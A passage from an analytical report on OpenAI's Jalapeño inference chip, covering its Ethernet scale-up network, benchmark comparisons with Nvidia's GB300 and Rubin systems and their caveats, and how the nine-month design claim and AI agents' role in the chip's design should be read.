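Besides its work on the accelerator, Broadcom supplies the switch chips. Its October 2025 statement also lists optical parts and parts for PCIe, the standard link between a processor and the devices it controls. Celestica worked with OpenAI on the design of the complete system. In July 2026, Celestica (2026) told investors that OpenAI was the custom-rack customer it had previously described only as "digital native", and that it would support several generations of the accelerator. A listed company has good reason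 to be careful when it names a customer to investors, so this is solid evidence that the rack program exists, though not of its size.

Celestica also has experience with this kind of networking. Its hardware business, which was growing because of switches for the largest cloud companies, brought in $1.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or 41% of the company's revenue. AMD (2026) chose Celestica to design and manufacture the scale-up switches for Helios, AMD's rack of accelerators.

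### 128 chips over copper

Each Jalapeño chip has 32 network lanes, and OpenAI confirmed at Hot Chips that each lane runs at 200 gigabits a second. (Shan and colleagues write 800 at one point, but this must be a slip, since it would give four times the bandwidth that they and OpenAI report.) Twenty-four of the lanes connect the chip to the others in its rack. Together they carry 4.8 terabits, or 600 gigabytes, a second in each direction.

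Six of the eight switch trays serve this local network. Each contains one Tomahawk 6, a Broadcom switch chip with a capacity of 102.4 terabits a second. The two sides can be compared directly:

- The accelerators can send 128 × 4.8 = 614.4 terabits a second.
- The switches can carry 6 × 102.4 = 614.4 terabits a second.

Each accelerator connects four lanes to each of the six switches, so the 128 accelerators use 512 lanes per switch. At 200 gigabits per second each, those lanes total 102.4 terabits per second, which is exactly the switch's capacity. All the chips can therefore send at full speed at once, and data crosses only one switch between any two of them. But there is no spare capacity, so if one switch fails, every chip in the rack loses a sixth of its local bandwidth.

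The lanes run through a backplane, a panel of copper cables inside the rack. Each lane needs one pair of wires to send and another to receive, so the local network has 6,144 pairs. Copper is cheap and reliable, and it does not need the parts that turn electrical signals into light, which use a lot of power. But at these speeds the signal fades within a couple of meters, so copper networks of this kind rarely extend beyond a rack or two.

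Delay can matter more than bandwidth when a chip serves few users, because the messages are short. At an industry conference in October 2025, Ram Velaga, who runs Broadcom's switch business, argued that Ethernet was fast enough. Converge Digest (2025) reports from his talk that data can travel between a switch and an accelerator in less than 400 nanoseconds. A trip from one chip through a switch to another would then take up to 800 nanoseconds. DeepSeek R1 needs about 120 exchanges per token, so these trips would add roughly 0.1 milliseconds to each token. This estimate relies on Broadcom's own figure for the delay and leaves out the time the chips spend preparing and combining the data.

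OpenAI's own tests allow a looser check. DeepSeek R1 took 1.43 milliseconds per token, so even if the chips had spent all of that time communicating, each exchange would have taken at most 12 microseconds.

### 2,048 chips across 16 racks

The other 8 lanes on each chip connect to a global network that joins up to 16 accelerator racks. Together they carry 1.6 terabits (200 gigabytes) per second in each direction, a third of the local bandwidth. According to ServeTheHome, OpenAI intended the faster local network for tensor parallelism and the slower global one for expert parallelism. With all 16 racks, the global network joins 2,048 chips with a total of 432 TiB of memory.

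OpenAI described the design as a "half-flattened" two-level Clos network, in which layers of switches provide several paths between any two endpoints. "Half-flattened" probably means that each accelerator connects directly to both the local and the global switches.

Shan and colleagues describe the path in more detail. Data leaves the chip over copper and reaches one of two global switch trays in the same rack. There, a transceiver turns the electrical signal into light, which travels over fiber to another rack, where the same steps happen in reverse. The 128 chips in a rack send 204.8 terabits a second to these trays. Carrying that traffic onward would take 128 transceivers of 1.6 terabits a second each, or one per chip.

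Shan and colleagues mark parts of this account as inference. They think each global tray contains two Tomahawk 6 chips, and the bandwidth supports this. The two trays together have to handle 204.8 terabits per second on the copper side and another 204.8 on the optical side, and the total of 409.6 is exactly the capacity of four Tomahawk 6 chips.

They also think that the fibers pass through optical circuit switches installed in every rack. An ordinary switch converts light to electricity, reads each packet's destination and sends it on. An optical circuit switch only redirects the beam, often with tiny mirrors, so it uses little power and adds almost no delay. But it connects each fiber to just one other at a time and is slow to change, so operators set the connections before a job starts. They can use it to bypass a failed rack or to connect different numbers of racks. Google has used such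 switches in its TPU systems for years. The bandwidth figures are not evidence that these racks contain them, because fixed fibers could also join 16 racks.

Shan and colleagues describe the global network as "rail-only", with eight rails, which would have 256 chips each. In such a design, a chip has direct global links only to chips on its own rail, usually those in matching positions in other racks. Data for a chip on a different rail has to travel partly over a local network. The design needs fewer switches, but some routes are longer.

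DeepSeek R1 illustrates how much the lower bandwidth could slow a model down. The model represents each token as 7,168 numbers, or about 7 kilobytes at 8-bit precision, and sends them to eight experts. A chip handling 100 tokens at a time sends 5.7 megabytes per layer, which takes about 10 microseconds over the local network and 29 over the global one. Over the model's 58 layers with experts, that adds up to 0.6 and 1.7 milliseconds, not counting the time to send the results back. Software can hide some of this time by doing other calculations during the transfer, but OpenAI still has good reason to keep a model within one rack when it fits.

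Most models will fit in one rack's memory. The weights of a model with 20 trillion parameters would take up about a third of it. The rest could hold the KV caches of 60 to 70 users with 4 million tokens each, if each token takes as much memory as in DeepSeek R1. The global network would be useful when more users have texts that long, or when OpenAI wants to spread a model's experts over more chips so that each chip has fewer weights to read. Shan and colleagues see it mainly as a way to keep options open for future models.

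It is also the least tested part of the system. The largest setup that Shan and colleagues describe used 32 chips, which fill four trays. OpenAI went from 8 chips to 32 in eight days, which is a good sign for the local network and the software. But it has not published results for a full rack of 128 chips or for several racks together.

The links that Shan and colleagues describe outside the group of 2,048 are much slower. Each host tray has a 400-gigabit connection to the rest of the data center, or about 6 gigabytes a second for each of its eight accelerators. This is ample for prompts and answers, which are mostly text, but it would severely limit training a large model on tens of thousands of chips. That is another reason to leave such training to GPUs.

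### Compared with a 72-GPU Nvidia rack

Nvidia sells its GB300 and Rubin chips in racks of 72 GPUs, known as NVL72, with the host processors in the same rack. The GPUs communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's scale-up network. Except in the last two rows, the figures in the table are each chip's specifications multiplied by the number of chips in a rack.

| | Jalapeño rack pair | GB300 NVL72 | Rubin NVL72 |
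|---|---|---|---|
| Racks | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Accelerators | 128 | 72 | 72 |
| Rated power of the accelerators (kW) | 90 | 101 | 130–166 |
| Dense 4-bit arithmetic (PFLOPS) | 1,715 | 1,080 | 2,520 |
| Memory (TB) | 27.6 | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,971 | 576 | 1,584 |
| Scale-up bandwidth per accelerator, each way (GB/s) | 600 local, 200 global | 900 | 1,800 |
| Largest scale-up network (accelerators) | 2,048 | 72 | 72 |

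A Rubin rack does almost 50% more arithmetic than the Jalapeño pair in half the floor space. The Jalapeño pair has more memory and memory bandwidth, and its accelerators are rated to draw less power. OpenAI can accept the lower arithmetic and larger footprint as long as electricity is scarcer than space.

Nvidia's GPUs also have faster links. Jalapeño's local bandwidth is about 4% of its memory bandwidth, compared with 11% for the GB300 and 8% for Rubin. OpenAI is relying on software to keep most data local, as it does inside the chip.

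The difference between 2,048 accelerators and 72 is smaller than it looks, because Nvidia's customers also run models across several racks, using the scale-out network. That network gives each GPU about 100 gigabytes a second in a GB300 system and 200 in a Rubin system, the same as Jalapeño's global network. Any advantage for OpenAI between racks would have to come from shorter delays and simpler programming, which it has not yet demonstrated with 2,048 accelerators.

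### Ethernet or NVLink

Nvidia designed NVLink only for connecting accelerators. A GPU can read and write another GPU's memory over it with little overhead, and the switches can add up results as they pass through, which reduces the data the GPUs have to exchange. Nvidia develops the links, switches, GPUs and software together, and customers have run them at large scale for years. Ethernet began as a general-purpose network. Its packets carry more addressing information than NVLink's, and standard Ethernet can drop packets when traffic is heavy, so engineers have to adapt it for this work.

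Broadcom argues for Ethernet on the grounds of cost, choice and the pace of improvement. Velaga claimed, according to Converge Digest, that Ethernet is the only technology that can work within a rack, between racks and between data centers. He said Broadcom doubles the bandwidth of its switches every 18 to 24 months. He also introduced Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking (ESUN), a project to let any company's accelerator work with any company's Ethernet switch. Its members include OpenAI, AMD, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Nvidia also sells Ethernet equipment, so its membership does not mean it has given up on NVLink.

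NVLink provides more bandwidth per accelerator, but OpenAI had a commercial reason to avoid it. Nvidia has offered NVLink to makers of other chips since 2025, but a company that uses it has to rely on Nvidia's technology in every rack, which would have defeated much of the purpose of OpenAI's own chip. The tests on 8 and 32 chips suggest that Ethernet is at least fast enough for good results at those sizes.

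Shan and colleagues estimate that scale-up networking makes up only about 10% of the system's cost. At that share, the network is worth its cost if it increases the system's output by more than about 11%.

The choice of Ethernet gives Broadcom a second source of revenue from every rack. If Shan and colleagues are right about the global trays, each rack contains ten Tomahawk 6 chips, or one for every 13 accelerators. Broadcom would not receive all of the 10%, which also covers cables and other companies' parts, but on an order worth tens of billions of dollars its share could still be billions. Broadcom can also point to a prominent customer when it competes with Nvidia in networking. The October 2025 release presented the deal as support for both custom accelerators and Ethernet.

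Ethernet is an open standard, so OpenAI could buy switches from another company for a later generation, which would give it some leverage over price. For the racks in this agreement, though, OpenAI depends on Broadcom for both the network and the chip, so a dispute or shortage at Broadcom would affect both.

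## Laboratory measurements of speed and efficiency

OpenAI published its first measurements of Jalapeño on August 25, 2026, the week of its Hot Chips talk. When serving many users at once, the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It also finished a single request in about 30% to 60% of the time Blackwell took. OpenAI ran the tests in its own labs on engineering samples of the A0 version.

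### How the tests worked

OpenAI used InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis that sends requests to a system and times the answers. SemiAnalysis launched it in October 2025 as InferenceMAX, and Peter Hoeschele, an OpenAI infrastructure executive, was among those who endorsed it. The version OpenAI ran uses prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. Each conversation consists of a single prompt and answer.

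InferenceX repeats the test with different numbers of simultaneous users, because a system that handles many requests together produces more tokens in total but makes each user wait longer for the next one. In an example from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed of one Nvidia setup from about 25 to 260 tokens a second per user cut each GPU's total output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. The result of a test is therefore a curve of total output against speed per user, and the ratio between two chips depends on where along their curves one compares them.

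The three models were GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters. All the systems in OpenAI's comparison generated one token at a time, without speculative decoding. A chip can also gain speed by calculating less precisely, so Shan and colleagues checked the models' answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They found Jalapeño's results on par with those from Nvidia's chips. GSM8K is easy for current models, so this check would catch serious errors but might miss a slight loss of quality.

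OpenAI's throughput figures count "mixed" tokens, which presumably means prompt and answer tokens together. If so, about eight in nine are prompt tokens, which the model processed rather than generated. OpenAI divided the throughput totals by each chip's rated power: 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for Nvidia's GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. The table gives Jalapeño's result first and Nvidia's second.

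| | GPT-OSS 120B (GB200) | DeepSeek R1 (GB300) | Kimi K2.5 (GB300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak throughput (tokens/s per kW) | 85,448 vs. 44,960 (1.9×) | 19,641 vs. 11,781 (1.7×) | 18,195 vs. 11,862 (1.5×) |
| End-to-end latency (s) | 1.03 vs. 1.80 (1.7×) | 1.65 vs. 5.99 (3.6×) | 1.56 vs. 5.31 (3.4×) |
| Shortest time between tokens (ms) | 0.69 vs. 1.87 (2.7×) | 1.43 vs. 5.90 (4.1×) | 1.44 vs. 5.48 (3.8×) |
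| Top speed per user (tokens/s) | 1,459 vs. 535 | 700 vs. 169 | 694 vs. 182 |
| Throughput at Nvidia's top speed (tokens/s per kW) | 22,935 vs. 427 (54×) | 12,258 vs. 118 (104×) | 6,744 vs. 120 (56×) |

End-to-end latency is the time from sending a request to receiving the last token. Most of that time is spent generating the answer, so latency closely follows the time between tokens. The differences in latency do not depend on how power is counted.

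OpenAI's engineers were still improving the software when the results were published. Shan and colleagues report that throughput at some speeds more than doubled in under two weeks. In a demonstration for them, an internal OpenAI coding model ran at 1.2 milliseconds per token, or about 830 tokens a second.

### Why some of the ratios reach 50 or 100

The last row of the table compares the chips at the Nvidia system's highest speed, where it is least efficient. On DeepSeek R1, that speed was 169 tokens a second, and the other figures suggest that the GB300 reached it by serving one user. Processing a 9,000-token request in 5.99 seconds works out to about 1,500 tokens a second. At 118 tokens a second per kilowatt, that takes 12.7 kilowatts of rated chip power, or about nine GB300s. The request lengths are only approximate, so the true number was probably eight, a common server size.

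Jalapeño can reach 700 tokens a second on the same model, so 169 is well below its maximum. At that speed, each chip handled about 8,600 tokens a second, enough for five or six users. The 104-fold figure therefore compares a group of Nvidia chips serving one user with Jalapeño chips that each serve several.

On Kimi K2.5, the ratio is 1.5 at peak throughput. Shan and colleagues put it at more than 9 at 100 tokens a second per user, and it reaches 56 at 182. The GB300 has no result above that speed, so there is no ratio. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* shows how steeply the GB300's efficiency falls as speed rises. Across three increasing speed targets, the cost of a million tokens rises from 5 cents to 14 and then 67, while the number of users drops from about 690 to 23.

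Nvidia's top speed also depends on software. With speculative decoding, which operators often use, a GB300 system can reach 300 tokens a second on DeepSeek R1, according to *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026). Their figures imply that it writes about 17,900 answer tokens a second per megawatt at that speed. In OpenAI's comparison, the GB300 wrote only about 13,000 per megawatt at 169 tokens a second, even though OpenAI counted only the chips' power and Ibarra and colleagues counted the whole site's. With speculative decoding, the GB300 would have been far from its limit at 169 tokens a second, and Jalapeño's lead at that speed would have been much smaller than 104-fold. OpenAI's comparison was even-handed in that Jalapeño did not use speculative decoding either.

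New software can raise the limit in other ways. TileRT, for example, runs a model on Nvidia's chips as one continuous program, while conventional software starts thousands of small ones. SemiAnalysis tested it on GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, with prompts and answers of the same length as in OpenAI's tests. On eight B200s, which are older Blackwell chips, it reached 340 tokens a second for a single user. The best earlier result was 181, on a GB300 system. But TileRT could serve only one user per server, so fast service still wasn't cheap.

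The value of Jalapeño's advantage at high speeds depends on how much of OpenAI's traffic needs those speeds. Some customers pay extra for fast modes, and an agent that takes hundreds of steps in sequence can save a lot of time. For work that can wait, the relevant figures are the 1.5 to 1.9 at peak throughput.

### Per watt, per chip and per rack

Performance per watt is the number of tokens a system handles per second for each watt it uses, which is the same as tokens per joule because a watt is a joule per second. At peak throughput on DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño handled 19.6 tokens per joule of rated power and the GB300 handled 11.8. With a gigawatt of power for chips alone, Jalapeño would handle 19.6 billion tokens a second and the GB300 11.8 billion.

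Lower electricity bills are a small part of the benefit of greater efficiency. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that owning and running a GB300 costs $2.36 an hour. Including its share of the rack's power, the chip draws about 2 kilowatts, which costs 16 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Performance per watt matters mainly when a company cannot get more power, because it then limits how many tokens the company can sell. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the same argument at the Computex trade show in 2026, saying that for a site with a gigawatt, "throughput per watt is revenue".

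TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* describes OpenAI's use of ratios per kilowatt rather than per chip as involving some cherry-picking. Multiplying each result by the chip's rated power gives the throughput per chip. On GPT-OSS, one Jalapeño handled about 59,800 tokens a second and one GB200 about 54,000, a ratio of 1.1. On DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5, Jalapeño had higher peak throughput per watt than the GB300 but only about 0.8 times as much per chip. It handled 13,700 tokens a second to the GB300's 16,500 on DeepSeek R1, and 12,700 to 16,600 on Kimi K2.5.

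Comparing per chip is also a problem, because a GB300 contains two large compute dies and a Jalapeño only one. Each GB300 die accounts for 700 watts, the same as a whole Jalapeño, so Jalapeño's lead over the GB300 is the same per compute die as per watt. TechRadar's other complaint is harder to answer, because OpenAI published no GB300 result for GPT-OSS. Jalapeño's largest lead, 1.9, is therefore over the older GB200.

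Rated chip power also leaves out the rest of the rack. This matters more for Jalapeño, whose hosts, switches and other equipment add 80% to the power of the chips. The next table shows the peak ratios recalculated with 161 kilowatts for the 128 Jalapeño chips and their hosts. The calculation assumes typical figures of 120 kilowatts for a rack of 72 GB200s and 140 for a rack of 72 GB300s, and that each chip would perform as well in a full rack as it did in the tests.

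| Jalapeño's peak throughput relative to Nvidia's | GPT-OSS 120B (GB200) | DeepSeek R1 (GB300) | Kimi K2.5 (GB300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per chip | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Per kilowatt of rated chip power | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Per kilowatt of rack power | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

On this basis, Jalapeño loses more than half of its lead over the GB300 but stays ahead. If a data center has to reserve the hosts' full 50-kilowatt supply, the lead shrinks further, to about 15% on DeepSeek R1 and 6% on Kimi K2.5. The estimate could understate Jalapeño's lead, because OpenAI measured sustained power of no more than 550 watts per chip in these tests, well below the rating. At 550 watts, the racks would draw about 19 kilowatts less and the lead on DeepSeek R1 would rise to almost 50%. But OpenAI published no such measurement for Nvidia's chips, which may also run below their ratings.

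Shan and colleagues made their own comparison using all the power a site needs. They found Jalapeño ahead of Blackwell in almost all scenarios, even though the Nvidia systems used speculative decoding and Jalapeño did not. Jalapeño's lead is therefore unlikely to come only from OpenAI's choice to use rated chip power as the basis for comparison.

### What the tests left out

OpenAI supplied all the numbers. Shan and colleagues watched InferenceX runs in the lab but did not run the full set of tests themselves. Mboizi (2026) also points out in *OpenAI's Jalapeño Benchmark Promises Faster, Cheaper AI* that the results did not come from an independent tester.

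Outsiders can normally check InferenceX results more closely than this. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* explains that each result links to a public record with the exact settings and logs, and anyone with the same hardware can repeat the run. Nobody outside OpenAI and its partners had a Jalapeño to test in August. Because SemiAnalysis' staff were present, an invented result is very unlikely. Their presence does less to rule out selective results, since OpenAI decided which models and settings to prepare before the visit.

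The short, separate requests are a more serious limitation. On August 24, the day before OpenAI's announcement, SemiAnalysis released AgentX, a test that replays recorded sessions of AI coding agents. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) write that long agent sessions with many steps now dominate the traffic of companies that serve models. The test's median input is 140,000 tokens, and up to 99% of it can be text that the system has already processed. A good system keeps the KV cache from earlier steps so that it doesn't have to process that text again.

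Long agent sessions take much more memory than the requests in OpenAI's tests. For DeepSeek R1, the cache for an 8,000-token prompt takes up less than 0.6 gigabytes, while the cache for 140,000 tokens takes up about 10. Eight Jalapeño chips that hold the model's weights have room for the caches of roughly 2,700 short prompts but only about 150 long sessions. The sessions also pause while the agent runs its tools. The software has to choose which caches to keep on the chips, which to move to the hosts' memory and which chips should handle the next step. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX industry impact* notes that a test with single requests doesn't show any of these demands on memory and software.

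It is hard to predict whether AgentX would make Jalapeño look better or worse. OpenAI's serving software, Teacup, is new, and managing caches well takes a lot of engineering. But reusing the cache removes most of the prefill work and leaves mainly decode, where Jalapeño is strong. OpenAI designed the chip with agents in mind, so the lack of AgentX results is the most important gap in the evidence.

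The models were also not the newest. Nvidia and AMD had already published AgentX results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, and Shan and colleagues say that larger, newer models are harder to get working on a new chip. Still, a trillion-parameter model is a demanding test, and OpenAI's competitors also used old models. Ibarra and colleagues report that the cloud company CoreWeave tested Nvidia's newest chips on DeepSeek R1 and that AMD was using GPT-OSS 120B for its next system.

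### Against Vera Rubin

By the time OpenAI can install many Jalapeño chips, its main alternative will be Vera Rubin, Nvidia's system of Rubin GPUs and Vera host processors. TNW's *OpenAI’s Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had not tested Jalapeño against Vera Rubin. Shan and colleagues call the comparison with Blackwell "somewhat incomplete and unfair", because Rubin uses the same generation of memory as Jalapeño and was already reaching customers.

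The best public figures for Rubin as of August were those CoreWeave published in July. It ran DeepSeek R1 with the same prompt and answer lengths and found that Vera Rubin produced 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200 at the same speed per user. Ibarra and colleagues, who did not verify CoreWeave's data, point out that the GB200 result dated from 2025 and used much older software. They compared Rubin with the GB300 as it performed in July 2026 and found a smaller lead. Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt at speeds up to 100 tokens a second per user, and about four times as many around 200. At 300 the ratio was 5.4, but only because the GB300 was at the very end of its range.

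Shan and colleagues compared OpenAI's results with CoreWeave's and found that Jalapeño produced more answer tokens per megawatt than Vera Rubin and almost the same number per dollar. If these figures hold, a megawatt of Jalapeño capacity must cost more than a megawatt of Rubin capacity. Only Rubin used speculative decoding. Both systems were engineering samples with immature software, and Nvidia had sent Rubin to the factory only a month before OpenAI sent Jalapeño.

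The published numbers support a lead for Jalapeño over Rubin in output per megawatt at high speeds. OpenAI's result for DeepSeek R1 works out to about 760,000 answer tokens a second per megawatt of rack power at 169 tokens a second per user. Ibarra and colleagues give 96,000 for Rubin at 300 tokens a second per user. The different speeds prevent a direct comparison, but Rubin's output would have to rise about eightfold as its speed dropped from 300 to 169 to match Jalapeño's, or somewhat less once Jalapeño's cooling is counted.

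For slower, high-volume work, Rubin may be as good as Jalapeño or better. Jalapeño's peak throughput per kilowatt of rack power is about 1.3 times the GB300's, while Rubin's at low speeds is close to 2 times the GB300's. Rubin's advantage is smaller in results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark. Nvidia lists 1.18 million tokens a second for 72 Rubin chips on DeepSeek R1 and 2.71 million for 288 GB300s, or 1.75 times as many per chip. 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell* puts the power of a Rubin rack at roughly 190 to 230 kilowatts or more, so the advantage per kilowatt would be about 1.1 to 1.3 times. These tests used different settings, and Shan and colleagues report Jalapeño's lead without limiting it to high speeds. Even so, it is uncertain how far Jalapeño leads Rubin in high-volume work, or whether it leads at all.

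Jalapeño could gain a lot from speculative decoding. Shan and colleagues say the technique usually cuts the cost per token by a factor of three to five, which would put Jalapeño well ahead of Rubin per dollar. The gain may be smaller when Jalapeño serves many users, because the technique relies on spare arithmetic capacity, and Jalapeño has only about half as much arithmetic capacity as Rubin for each byte it reads from memory. Rubin's software will also improve. Ibarra and colleagues expect Rubin's lead over Blackwell to keep growing, as happened with Blackwell after its launch.

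Cost estimates for both chips come from SemiAnalysis' own models. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a Rubin GPU costs its owner $3.57 an hour, or $4.18 per million answer tokens at 350 tokens a second per user. Shan and colleagues' cost breakdown for Jalapeño is a paid product. They attribute part of the chip's low cost to Broadcom, whose profit margins are high but lower than Nvidia's.

### Nvidia's response and later results

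Nvidia has published its own measurements of Vera Rubin on AgentX, using the DeepSeek V4 Pro model. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt and up to 35 times lower cost per token. A technical post by Nvidia says the 30-fold figure applies at 160 tokens a second per user. The post also says InferenceX had moved the test with 8,000-token prompts to "maintenance mode" because it no longer represented typical use.

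The 30-fold figure needs the same caution as OpenAI's 104-fold one, because it was measured at the speed that most favors Rubin. Rubin was 2 to 5.4 times as efficient as the GB300 on short requests to DeepSeek R1, but up to 30 times as efficient on agent sessions with a newer model. Jalapeño's lead over Rubin on short requests may therefore not carry over to agents. Nvidia made these measurements itself, and in early November its post still listed them as awaiting review by SemiAnalysis.

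On Nvidia's earnings call, Huang responded to OpenAI by saying that Nvidia was building a complete "AI factory platform" and not a single-purpose chip, according to a brief summary, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Responds to OpenAI's Custom 'Jalapeño' AI Chip*. This argument is about flexibility and does not contradict OpenAI's measurements.

By late November 2026, SemiAnalysis listed Jalapeño and Vera Rubin among the chips that InferenceX covers, and Teacup among the software. It had also kept adding AgentX results for other chips. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs*, which covers changes since October, compares Nvidia's and AMD's chips on newer models such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Neither OpenAI nor SemiAnalysis appears to have published an AgentX result for Jalapeño by early December, and there was no sign of a test done without OpenAI's help.

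## The nine-month design claim and the use of AI in the work

OpenAI says its team designed Jalapeño unusually fast. When it unveiled the chip in June 2026, OpenAI said it had gone from design to production in nine months and gave its own models part of the credit. The speed matters for the 10-gigawatt plan because the second and third generations of the chip have to arrive well before the end of 2029 to supply much of that capacity.

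### How long the chip took

The nine months end at tape-out, when the design went to the factory, not at production. In August, OpenAI worded the claim more carefully, as the time from initial design to tape-out. Shan and colleagues date the tape-out to November 2025, so the nine months must have begun around February 2025. They count about 16 months to the same tape-out because they start in mid-2024, when OpenAI hired the first members of the team. When Lorica interviewed Richard Ho in September 2026, he said he had also heard 19 months. That count would start in April 2024, about when Altman said the work with Broadcom began.

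| Counting from | To | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Start of work with Broadcom (about April 2024) | Tape-out (November 2025) | 19 |
| First hiring and design work (mid-2024) | Tape-out | 16 |
| "Initial design" (about February 2025) | Tape-out | 9 |
| First hiring and design work | First working samples (about May 2026) | 22 |
| Tape-out | Published benchmarks (August 2026) | 9 |

OpenAI has not explained what it means by "initial design", and the team had certainly done some design work before February 2025. The Verge Today's *Openai in house chip development* relays a Reuters report from that month, in which sources expected OpenAI to finalize the design within a few months and then send it to TSMC. Either the nine months cover only the detailed design of a chip whose outline already existed, or the team started again on a new version. The summary of Lorica's interview supports the first reading,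 because it credits AI with compressing "parts of" the development cycle to nine months.

The end point is also slightly uncertain. Shan and colleagues specify that the November tape-out was for the whole package, in which the compute die and its memory sit on a shared base, not just the die. In mid-October, Brockman already expected the first silicon back soon. This would be odd if the factory had received no design by then, so OpenAI may have sent the die's design earlier.

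Shan and colleagues wrote in late August that the engineers had spent only three months working with actual chips, so the samples arrived around May 2026, six months after tape-out. By June the samples were running GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a fast coding model, in the lab. Even counting from February 2025, the chip took about 15 months to go from a blank page to these working samples, not the nine months that the Chinese outlet 新智元 described in *OpenAI曝出第一颗芯片叫“辣椒”！AI自己设计，9个月流片* (2026).

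According to Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out is fast for a leading accelerator. 新智元 describes the same range as normal. Because that range starts at the concept, the comparable figure for OpenAI is 16 months, which is 11% to 33% shorter. Roach (2026), in *This is how AI should be used*, credits OpenAI with halving typical timelines, but that is true only of the nine-month figure. Sixteen months is still impressive for a company that had to hire its chip team during that time.

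### Where AI came into the design

Engineers begin designing a chip by choosing its architecture, which includes how many cores it has, how they reach memory and how they exchange results. They then write the logic in a language such as Verilog, specifying what each circuit does at every tick of the chip's clock. During verification, they test that logic in simulation and try to prove parts of it correct.

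Layout turns the logic into physical gates and wires. Software places them, and engineers check that every signal arrives before the next clock tick, a task called timing closure. At Jalapeño's 1.7 gigahertz, ticks are about 0.6 nanoseconds apart. If a signal arrives late, the engineers may have to change the layout or even the logic, and then verify the circuit again. Repeating these steps takes up much of the schedule.

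In June 2026 the companies gave few details about the role of AI. Techtime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* noted that they had not said which tasks it assisted, and Tom's Hardware found it unclear how extensively they had used it. Ho was more specific at a forum run by Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software. Futurum Group quotes him as saying that his engineers start hundreds of AI agents overnight on verification, timing closure and reducing circuit area. The agents read the design tools' logs, work out what went wrong, adjust the settings and run the tools again.

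This could save time. If a layout run takes eight hours, an engineer who checks the result each morning gets one attempt a day, while an agent that starts the next run immediately gets three. The agent can also do this for many blocks of the chip at once. Agents still rely on conventional tools to do the layout and on engineers to decide what to aim for. OpenAI says AI helped the team explore different implementations, but it does not credit AI in any of its accounts with a major role in the architecture, such as the choice to divide the memory into slices.

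The only published measurements of AI's effect on the circuits are of their size. OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI assistance reduced the area of the vector units, which apply one operation to many numbers at once, by 8% and the area of the matrix engine by 10%. OpenAI could therefore fit about 9% more vector units or 11% more matrix circuits in the same space. The effect on the whole chip is smaller. For example, if the matrix engine had originally filled a third of the chip, shrinking it by 10% would free about 3% of the chip's area.

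OpenAI also said that these blocks improved on the originals in timing and power, but did not specify the voltage, temperature and manufacturing conditions it had assumed. Engineers can usually make a circuit smaller by letting it run more slowly, so area figures mean little unless the other conditions stay the same.

Brockman had described this work on the October 2025 podcast. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* quotes him as saying the team took components that people had already optimized and had the model find further improvements. He did not think any of these improvements were beyond human designers. He said the experts often recognized an idea from their own lists but would have needed another month to get to it.

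### How much of the speed AI explains

Brockman's account suggests that AI saved weeks on circuit area. Nine months is at least nine months shorter than the usual 18 to 24, so most of the difference must have come from the agents' other work, the people and companies involved, or starting the count late. *Meet Jalapeño* (Hertz, 2026) cites a later CNBC interview in which Brockman said OpenAI was surprised by how much the models had shortened the timeline. Brockman knew the project better than any outsider, but he also runs a company that sells those models.

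OpenAI did not design a second chip without AI for comparison, and it has not published how many hours each stage took or how long its engineers had expected each to take. Its June announcement credited Broadcom's experience and close cooperation between the engineering teams as well as AI.

Broadcom probably contributed a lot, since it already had tested designs for the chip's connections and years of practice with other customers' accelerators. Futurum Group, an analyst firm that also advises technology companies, emphasizes Broadcom's packaging, including a new method for stacking one die on top of another. That method may not have helped much, because Jalapeño has a single compute die and nobody has reported that OpenAI stacked another on it. The relevant experience is Broadcom's work on more conventional packages for Google's TPUs.

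Ho also had long experience with chip design. He spent almost nine years at Google, where, 新智元 reports, several TPU projects under him worked on the first attempt. Before that he co-founded 0-In Design Automation, which made verification software. Shan and colleagues are convinced that AI accelerated the work, but they also credit a very strong team, heavy spending and pragmatic design choices. An inference-only chip with one compute die is simpler to finish than a training chip with several.

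But a good partner and a large budget do not guarantee success. Shan and colleagues point out that Meta and Microsoft have worked on their own accelerators for much longer and achieved less. This makes it plausible that OpenAI did something different, but it doesn't show that the difference was its use of AI.

An early tape-out can also leave work for a later revision. Shan and colleagues say that the revised version, B0, greatly improves tracing, which records what the chip is doing so that programmers can find delays. Chipmakers often need a revision, so this does not mean the first version failed. But if OpenAI deploys mainly B0, the time to B0's tape-out is a better measure of how long the design took.

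The next chip will be a better test, and Futurum Group suggests watching whether it arrives faster than the first. That comparison would be informative only if OpenAI also disclosed when work on the second chip began, since it could have started while the first was still being designed. The second team will also have better AI. Jalapeño's designers could use only models that existed before November 2025, so GPT-5.6 Sol, which Shan and colleagues mention as a designer of the chip, almost certainly came too late for the first version.

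### Earlier and later research

Ho has been close to a dispute about AI in chip design before. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper in *Nature* about an AI system that Google's researchers had trained to place the large blocks of a chip. The paper reported that the system took less than six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts. Google later named the system AlphaChip and used it on several generations of TPU.

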